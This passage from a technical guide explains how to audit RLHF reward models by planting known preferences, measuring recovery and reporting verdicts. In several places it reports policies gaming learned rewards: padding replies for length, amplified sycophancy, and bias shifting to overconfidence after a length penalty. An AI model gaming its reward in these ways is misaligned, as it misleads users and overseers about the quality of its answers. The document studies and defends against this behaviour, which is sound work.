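However, the experiment still measures only the sum of the length weight and the length bias. To call the whole 0.5 a bias, the auditor must make the normative assumption that extra length has no value when it adds no information. That assumption is mostly right for a labeler with a true length weight of 0.1 and a bias of 0.4, though it overstates the bias by 0.1, and it is completely wrong for a labeler who truly values length at 0.5.

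A developer who accepts the assumption can include length when fitting the labels and then leave it out when scoring replies. In the earlier comparison, where the longer reply was 0.3 units less accurate, the shorter reply would then rank higher. This method depends on people agreeing beforehand that the added text is worthless. Unlike the task in which labelers judge only correctness, it doesn't assume that people have the same bias in a special task as in their normal work.

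The edit also has to change only what the auditor intends, and extra sentences might make a reply clearer, more polite or more tedious as well as longer. Independent reviewers can check that both versions make the same claims, and the auditor can add length in several ways and compare the effects. If one way has a much larger effect than the others, labelers are probably reacting to something besides length.

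The same test is harder to interpret for confidence. When two replies make the same claim, a more certain tone may be useful information if the writer has good evidence. The auditor could add unjustified certainty to replies at random, since few people would want a reward model to value that. But labelers who can't tell whether the certainty is justified might reasonably trust it. The experiment would then reveal a harmful influence on the labels without showing that the labelers were careless.

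## Testing the whole pipeline and reporting the verdict

Parameter recovery compares an estimated β or length weight with its true value. A real reward model has millions or billions of parameters, and none of them is a length weight. Two reward models can also have completely different parameters and still give every response the same score. To test recovery in a real reward model, the auditor therefore compares scores, and then the policies trained on those scores.

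### Planting a reward

The test has five steps:

1. Choose a planted preference (the known reward function) and use it to score real responses to the project's prompts.
2. Simulate labels for pairs of those responses under each labeler model, such as one with noise alone and one with noise and a length bias.
3. Train the usual reward model on each set of labels, with the usual code and settings.
4. Compare its scores with the planted reward on new responses.
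5. Train a policy on its scores and measure how much planted reward the policy earns.

The planted reward can be a formula. In a test in *ABC-Align* (2026), each response is a list of 20 random numbers, and its true reward is a weighted sum of them. Simulated labelers compare these rewards with some random error, while a biased "teacher" uses weights shifted in a random direction by an adjustable amount. According to the paper, the random error makes about 30% of pairs ambiguous, but with the settings it gives, the error would reverse only about 2.5% of labels, because reward differences are typically more than ten times as large as the error. An auditor should count the reversed labels rather than rely on the noise setting.

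Using a formula as the true preference gives exact control but is crude. Many researchers instead treat an existing reward model as the truth and call it the gold model. Its scores depend on real text in complicated ways, as people's judgments do, but nobody can directly see how much weight it gives to length. An auditor can combine the two approaches by having simulated labelers follow the gold score plus a known bonus for length.

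*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar design, comparing rewards that contain planted bonuses with a clean score from an AI judge. Two of the researchers hand-graded responses from 24 points in training, and the clean score differed from their grades by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale. The judge and the researchers followed the same rubric, so their agreement doesn't show whether the rubric was right.

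Fine-tuning can also turn a language model into a biased labeler, but it can damage the model in other ways. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined models that researchers had altered to test interpretability tools. In a sample of 80, the score for chat quality was 86% of the original model's, and the score for how natural the written reasoning looked was 47%. Some tools' results also depended on this damage. An auditor who builds a biased labeler this way should check that it still handles ordinary tasks normally, and that the bias disappears when the feature that triggers it is absent.

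The same approach can test extra feedback before anyone pays for it. Fang and colleagues, who add absolute judgments to comparisons, set known values for both the average appeal of each response and how much that appeal varies. They varied the share of responses with absolute judgments from 10% to 100% and, in a separate test, corrupted up to 40% of these judgments.

### Four measures of recovery

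No single number shows whether the reward model has recovered the planted reward, so the auditor needs several:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | Share of new pairs on which the learned score and the planted reward favor the same response |
| Effect of an irrelevant feature | Average change in the learned score when an edit changes only that feature, divided by the change for one unit of accuracy |
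| Distance between rewards | 1 minus the correlation between the two rewards, after subtracting each prompt's average from both |
| Loss in planted reward | Planted reward of a policy trained directly on the planted reward, minus that of a policy trained on the learned scores |

The subtraction is necessary because comparisons identify only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues explain. The correlation ignores scale, so a distance of 0 means the rewards match apart from level and scale, and a distance of 2 means one reverses the other. The auditor should still record the scale, because it affects policy training.

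For the last measure, both policies should move equally far from the same starting policy. The auditor also needs a baseline with noisy but unbiased labelers. Suppose a policy trained directly on the planted reward improves on the starting policy by 2.0 points, one trained using unbiased labels improves by 1.6, and one trained using labels with a length bias improves by 1.2. Noise, limited data and imperfect training then cause a loss of 0.4 points, and the bias causes another 0.4. Without the baseline, the auditor might attribute the whole 0.8-point loss to the bias.

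### Why a good ranking can lead to a bad policy

The labelers in the earlier example have an accuracy weight of 1, a length weight of 0.1 and a length bias of 0.4, so the planted reward is accuracy + 0.1 × length. With enough labels, the reward model learns accuracy + 0.5 × length, up to an added constant and a scale factor.

If accuracy and length are independent, normally distributed and vary by similar amounts, the learned score agrees with the planted reward on 88% of pairs, and the distance between the two rewards is only 0.07. If longer replies tend to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.6, agreement rises to 93%, even though the reward model is the same. The effect of length shows the problem more clearly, since each extra unit of length adds 0.5 to the learned score but only 0.1 to the planted reward.

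Suppose policy training leads the model to pad its replies, and each added unit of length reduces accuracy by 0.3 units. Each unit of padding raises the learned score by 0.2 and lowers the planted reward by 0.2, so a policy that adds five units scores one point higher even though its planted reward has fallen by one point. Few of the original pairs involved this trade-off, so it barely affected ranking accuracy, but training reinforces the padding because it raises the learned score.

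A similar problem arises when labelers favor replies that agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that, if the choice formula is right, the average log-odds of labelers choosing an agreeing reply over a disagreeing one determine whether the reward model favors agreement, even with unlimited data. An auditor can therefore predict the direction of the bias from the labels before training anything.

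Better tests on a fixed set of responses can't solve the problem completely. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study what happens when developers correct a reward model for one bias, such as favoring longer responses. The correction might work, might shift the bias to another feature, or might remove something valuable. They prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish these outcomes, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every response. The proof uses several starting policies with the same reward model and the same fixed set. Every test on that set gives the same result for all of them, but training leads to different outcomes.

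Examining the trained policies' own responses distinguishes the outcomes if the auditor measures the true reward and tracks every unwanted feature that could replace the corrected one. Nobody can list all such features for real text, but Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, expressed confidence and sycophancy.

They also trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length. The strongest penalty cut the average response from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. A developer who fits a length effect and then leaves it out of the score could cause the same problem, so the auditor should test the policy again after any such correction.

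### Experiments with a gold model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set the pattern for these experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized policies against them. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the learned score kept rising.

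One of their methods was best-of-n, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned score. The gain in gold score followed the formula

gain = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b depend on the reward model and its data. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for values up to 60,000.

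The simulated labels had no noise and, by definition, no bias, so all the loss came from the reward model and its training. This is why the baseline with unbiased labelers matters. Gao and colleagues also show that if the learned score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly as the learned score rose, but it would never fall. A fall in planted reward therefore suggests more systematic errors.

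With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked more closely at the amount of data. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labeled up to 300,000 pairs, with and without noise, and the reward models had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The improvement over the starting policy grew roughly in proportion to

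√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence from the starting policy. The law fits well, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

When the data are the limiting factor, raising the number of comparisons, M, from 3,000 to 300,000 would increase the improvement by only about 25%. Doubling M from 100,000 to 200,000 would increase the improvement by about 3%. The budget K should grow only as fast as log M, because a larger budget lets the policy exploit the reward model's mistakes.

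In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) give the clearest evidence that ranking accuracy is a poor guide to the final policy. They trained language models to judge pairs of short stories, using labels from a gold model with 32 billion parameters. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing, and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size. But policies trained with the immediate-answer judges reached higher peak ratings from the gold model in seven of eight matched settings. In a separate test, training with a judge that had 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than training with a later version of the same judge that had 82.3%.

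The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference. The gold model answered immediately too, and may have had some of the same biases as the immediate judges. A different AI judge preferred the immediate judges' policies in only 42 of 80 comparisons. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated stage began with the same line. The test treats the gold model's judgments as the truth, so passing it doesn't show that readers would like the stories.

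### Giving real people a known reward

Simulated labelers do whatever the labeler model specifies. To test the human part of the pipeline as well, researchers can teach people a reward function and check whether the usual training recovers it from their choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this with a delivery game in which participants learned how many points each event was worth. The learning algorithm received only the participants' choices between pairs of routes.

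To get people to follow either the summed-reward model or the regret model (which judges decisions against the best available), the researchers used the three interventions mentioned earlier: showing the relevant numbers, training people to calculate them, or only rewording the question. The table shows how often people chose the route that the intended model favored:

| Intervention | Intended model | People (intervention / control) | Choices matching the model (control → intervention) | Learned reward |
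|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | 49% → 75% | Better |
| Showing the numbers | Regret | 43 / 42 | 56% → 76% | Better |
| Training | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | 54% → 76% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 69% → 75% | Better |
| Rewording | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | 55% → 65% | Better |
| Rewording | Regret | 9 / 9 | 70% → 69% | Better |

The researchers divided the choices into smaller datasets and learned a reward function from each. They judged these rewards by how often the resulting policy was near-optimal, meaning it achieved at least 90% of the possible improvement over random play. They compared the resulting curves by eye, without a statistical test, so the last column shows only the direction of each difference. Each group had only nine or ten people, so some of the smaller improvements could be due to chance.

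The most useful result for an auditor is the one failure, in which training made people's choices fit the summed-reward model much better but the reward functions learned from those choices were worse. The researchers suspected the same problem as in the earlier maze example, an undetected constant added to every step's reward. Their randomly generated routes included too few pairs in which one route reached the goal early and the other kept going to reveal it.

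Adding 50 such pairs, with artificial labels calculated from the known reward, produced near-optimal policies more often for every group and every amount of data, so the choice of pairs was at least part of the problem. Someone who checked only how well the choices fit the model would have seen an improvement and missed this problem.

A developer could run a similar test on text by giving labelers a scoring rule, such as one point for each correct claim and minus two for each false one. The labelers would apply the rule to real replies, and the auditor would check whether the reward model recovered it. The labels would reflect real reading, fatigue and carelessness. But people may apply an assigned rule more carefully than they express their own preferences, so the test could understate their usual bias.

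### Using a few clean labels to correct the rest

If a pipeline fails because of label errors, a small set of more reliable labels may help. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies feedback on single responses, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In its model, good responses sometimes get a thumbs-down and bad ones a thumbs-up, and the chance of each error varies from response to response.

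Noisy labels alone generally can't reveal these error rates. Suppose 62% of responses get a thumbs-up. It could be that 62% are good and people make no mistakes, or that 70% are good and people mislabel 20% of the good responses and 20% of the bad ones, since 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. If reliable labels show that 70% are good, the first explanation is ruled out.

CleanRM trains a small network to estimate the two error rates for each response. It adjusts the estimates until the corrected labels resemble the clean labels on similar responses. It then trains the reward model with a formula that cancels the errors on average. Pan and colleagues prove that this formula gives the right training objective if the estimated error rates are correct.

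They tested the method on three public datasets, keeping 5% of the training labels clean and adding simulated errors to the rest. The scores below show how much of the variation in clean test labels each reward model explained, and a negative score is worse than always predicting the average:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best rival method | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.19 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
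| UltraFeedback | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Several rival methods did better on another measure, the average absolute error, but policies trained with CleanRM were safer. On one safety test, a policy trained with CleanRM scored 0.79, compared with 0.67 for ordinary training and 0.75 for the best rival method.

The "clean" labels were the datasets' original ratings, so the experiment shows how well CleanRM removes added errors, but not whether the original ratings reflected people's values. If the clean labels have the same length bias as the other labels, CleanRM won't correct it. A developer therefore needs clean labels from a source with different weaknesses, such as experts who check facts. Pan and colleagues leave comparisons between two responses to future work, so RLHF developers who use comparisons can't yet apply the method directly.

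### Four possible verdicts

The auditor should set a pass mark before running the tests, based on how much planted reward the developer can accept losing. The pass mark might be 75% of the gain a policy would get from training directly on the planted reward. In the earlier example, the policy trained using unbiased labels would pass with 80%, and the one trained using biased labels would fail with 60%. Results vary between training runs, so the auditor should repeat each test several times and report the spread.

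A failure can have different causes, which call for different responses:

| Verdict | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered | The pipeline passes under every plausible labeler model | Use the reward model, and test again if the labelers, instructions or prompts change |
| Identifiable, but too little data | The pipeline fails with the planned number of labels but passes with more simulated ones | Collect more labels or more informative pairs, and keep the policy closer to its starting point until then |
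| Not identifiable from this form of feedback | Different planted rewards produce the same labels, but another form of feedback would separate them | Change the feedback, for example by adding rankings of three or clips that end early |
| Dependent on a normative assumption | The explanations differ only in what they count as a value or an error | State the assumption, report what holds without it, and let the people responsible for the system decide the rest |

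Adding simulated labels does not always show whether there is too little data or the preferences cannot be identified, because under the law that Aouad and colleagues found, progress becomes so slow that it can look as if it has stopped. A more direct test is to plant two different rewards that, according to the algebra, should produce identical labels. The auditor can do this by simulating the biased and unbiased labelers from the length example. Apart from random variation, both sets of labels will lead to the same reward model, which will be right only for the unbiased labelers.

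The auditor should give a separate verdict for each conclusion the developer wants to draw, because one overall grade would hide the differences between them. For example, the reward model might recover how much people value accuracy, but need more data to measure how much they value clarity and depend on a normative assumption for length.

### Reporting a range

If a conclusion depends on a normative assumption, the auditor can report every value that fits. In the length example, where the length weight and bias add up to 0.5, the weight is somewhere between 0 and 0.5 if neither is negative. Some decisions are the same across this whole range. For two replies that differ by one unit of length:

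| Accuracy of longer reply minus shorter | Value of longer reply minus shorter | Reply to favor |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | +0.2 to +0.7 | Longer |
| −0.3 | −0.3 to +0.2 | Depends on the assumption |
| −0.7 | −0.7 to −0.2 | Shorter |

The developer can safely favor a longer reply if it is also more accurate, and a shorter reply if the extra unit of length would reduce accuracy by more than 0.5 units. The developer could train only on pairs where every value in the range favors the same reply, or let users choose how much detail they want.

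If the developer needs a single score, a length weight of 0.25 limits the value lost by choosing the wrong reply to 0.25 per unit of difference in length. With the ordinary reward model's weight of 0.5, the loss could be as high as 0.5 per unit. But minimizing the worst possible loss is a policy choice, and someone who is confident that length is mostly a bias would choose a lower weight.

The range also depends on the assumptions behind it. If some people value brevity, the length weight could be −0.2, and a longer reply that is more accurate by 0.1 would no longer be a safe choice. Sampling error widens the range too. If the 95% interval for the sum runs from 0.45 to 0.55, the length weight could be as high as 0.55.

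### What the report should contain

An outsider should be able to repeat the tests and see which conclusions would change under other assumptions. The report therefore needs:

- the labeler model as a formula, with the normative and factual assumptions in separate lists
- the instructions, the screens that labelers saw, how they were paid and any corrections they received
- the number of labelers, the labels per person, and the rules for excluding people or answers
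- every planted reward and bias, and the share of simulated labels that noise reversed
- the prompts, model versions, code, random seeds and training settings, including λ and the scale of the rewards
- all four measures for every labeler model, with intervals, including the tests that failed
- the starting policies, and any changes in length, confidence and sycophancy after training
- the pass marks, when the auditor set them, and the verdict for each conclusion

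Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two starting policies from different model families, because a reward model that works with one may fail with another.

The developer should save the training settings automatically for every run. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that they could not recover the settings for all of their runs. Their original description gives a limit of 2,048 tokens per response, but a surviving script uses 1,500.

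If the real labels are confidential, the developer can still publish the planted rewards, the simulated labels and the code, with public prompts in place of private ones. An outsider could then repeat the recovery test, though not the checks on real labels.

### Requirements and costs

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators. The documentation must cover training methods, key design choices and assumptions, what the model is designed to optimize for and, where applicable, methods for detecting biases in the data. Developers could include the results of a planted-preference test, but the Act does not mention such a test, and a developer could describe its assumptions without testing them.

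Public scorecards, such as the transparency index discussed earlier, provide little more incentive to run a planted-preference test. The reward-model benchmarks that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed all use a fixed set of responses, and none of the 30 published works on bias correction that they examined reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted elsewhere. A customer or regulator who wants a planted-preference test should therefore ask for it explicitly.

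The simulated labels cost almost nothing beyond computing, but the human checks can be expensive. Keeping 5% of 100,000 labels clean means checking 5,000 carefully, which would take more than 400 hours at five minutes each. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) shows that if rewards contain some noise that money can't remove, the best use of a budget can be to buy many cheap labels rather than pay for higher quality. That result assumes that errors average out to zero, so it doesn't apply to a shared bias.

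Auditing puts the labelers' privacy at risk, because the records an auditor needs to separate learning, habits and fatigue also show how fast a person works, when they take breaks and how often they contradict themselves. An employer could misuse these records, and answers about politics or health are sensitive even without a name. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for the effects of stress, which could require even more sensitive records. The developer should get consent, replace names with random codes, limit who can link the two, and keep audit records separate from decisions about pay. Published simulations should use the range of parameters across the group, because parameters fitted to one person describe that person's behavior.

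The compute needed depends mostly on the number of combinations. Testing three labeler models, three planted rewards and three dataset sizes, with four repeats of each combination, requires training 108 reward models. The auditor can save work by generating and scoring the responses once, then simulating each set of labels from the same scores. The auditor can also use smaller reward models to find obvious failures first, and use best-of-n to avoid training a policy for each reward model.

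Gao and colleagues found that the relationship between learned and gold scores was similar for best-of-n and reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Best-of-n is therefore useful for comparing labeler models, but the final pass or fail decision should be based on the reward model and training method the developer intends to use.
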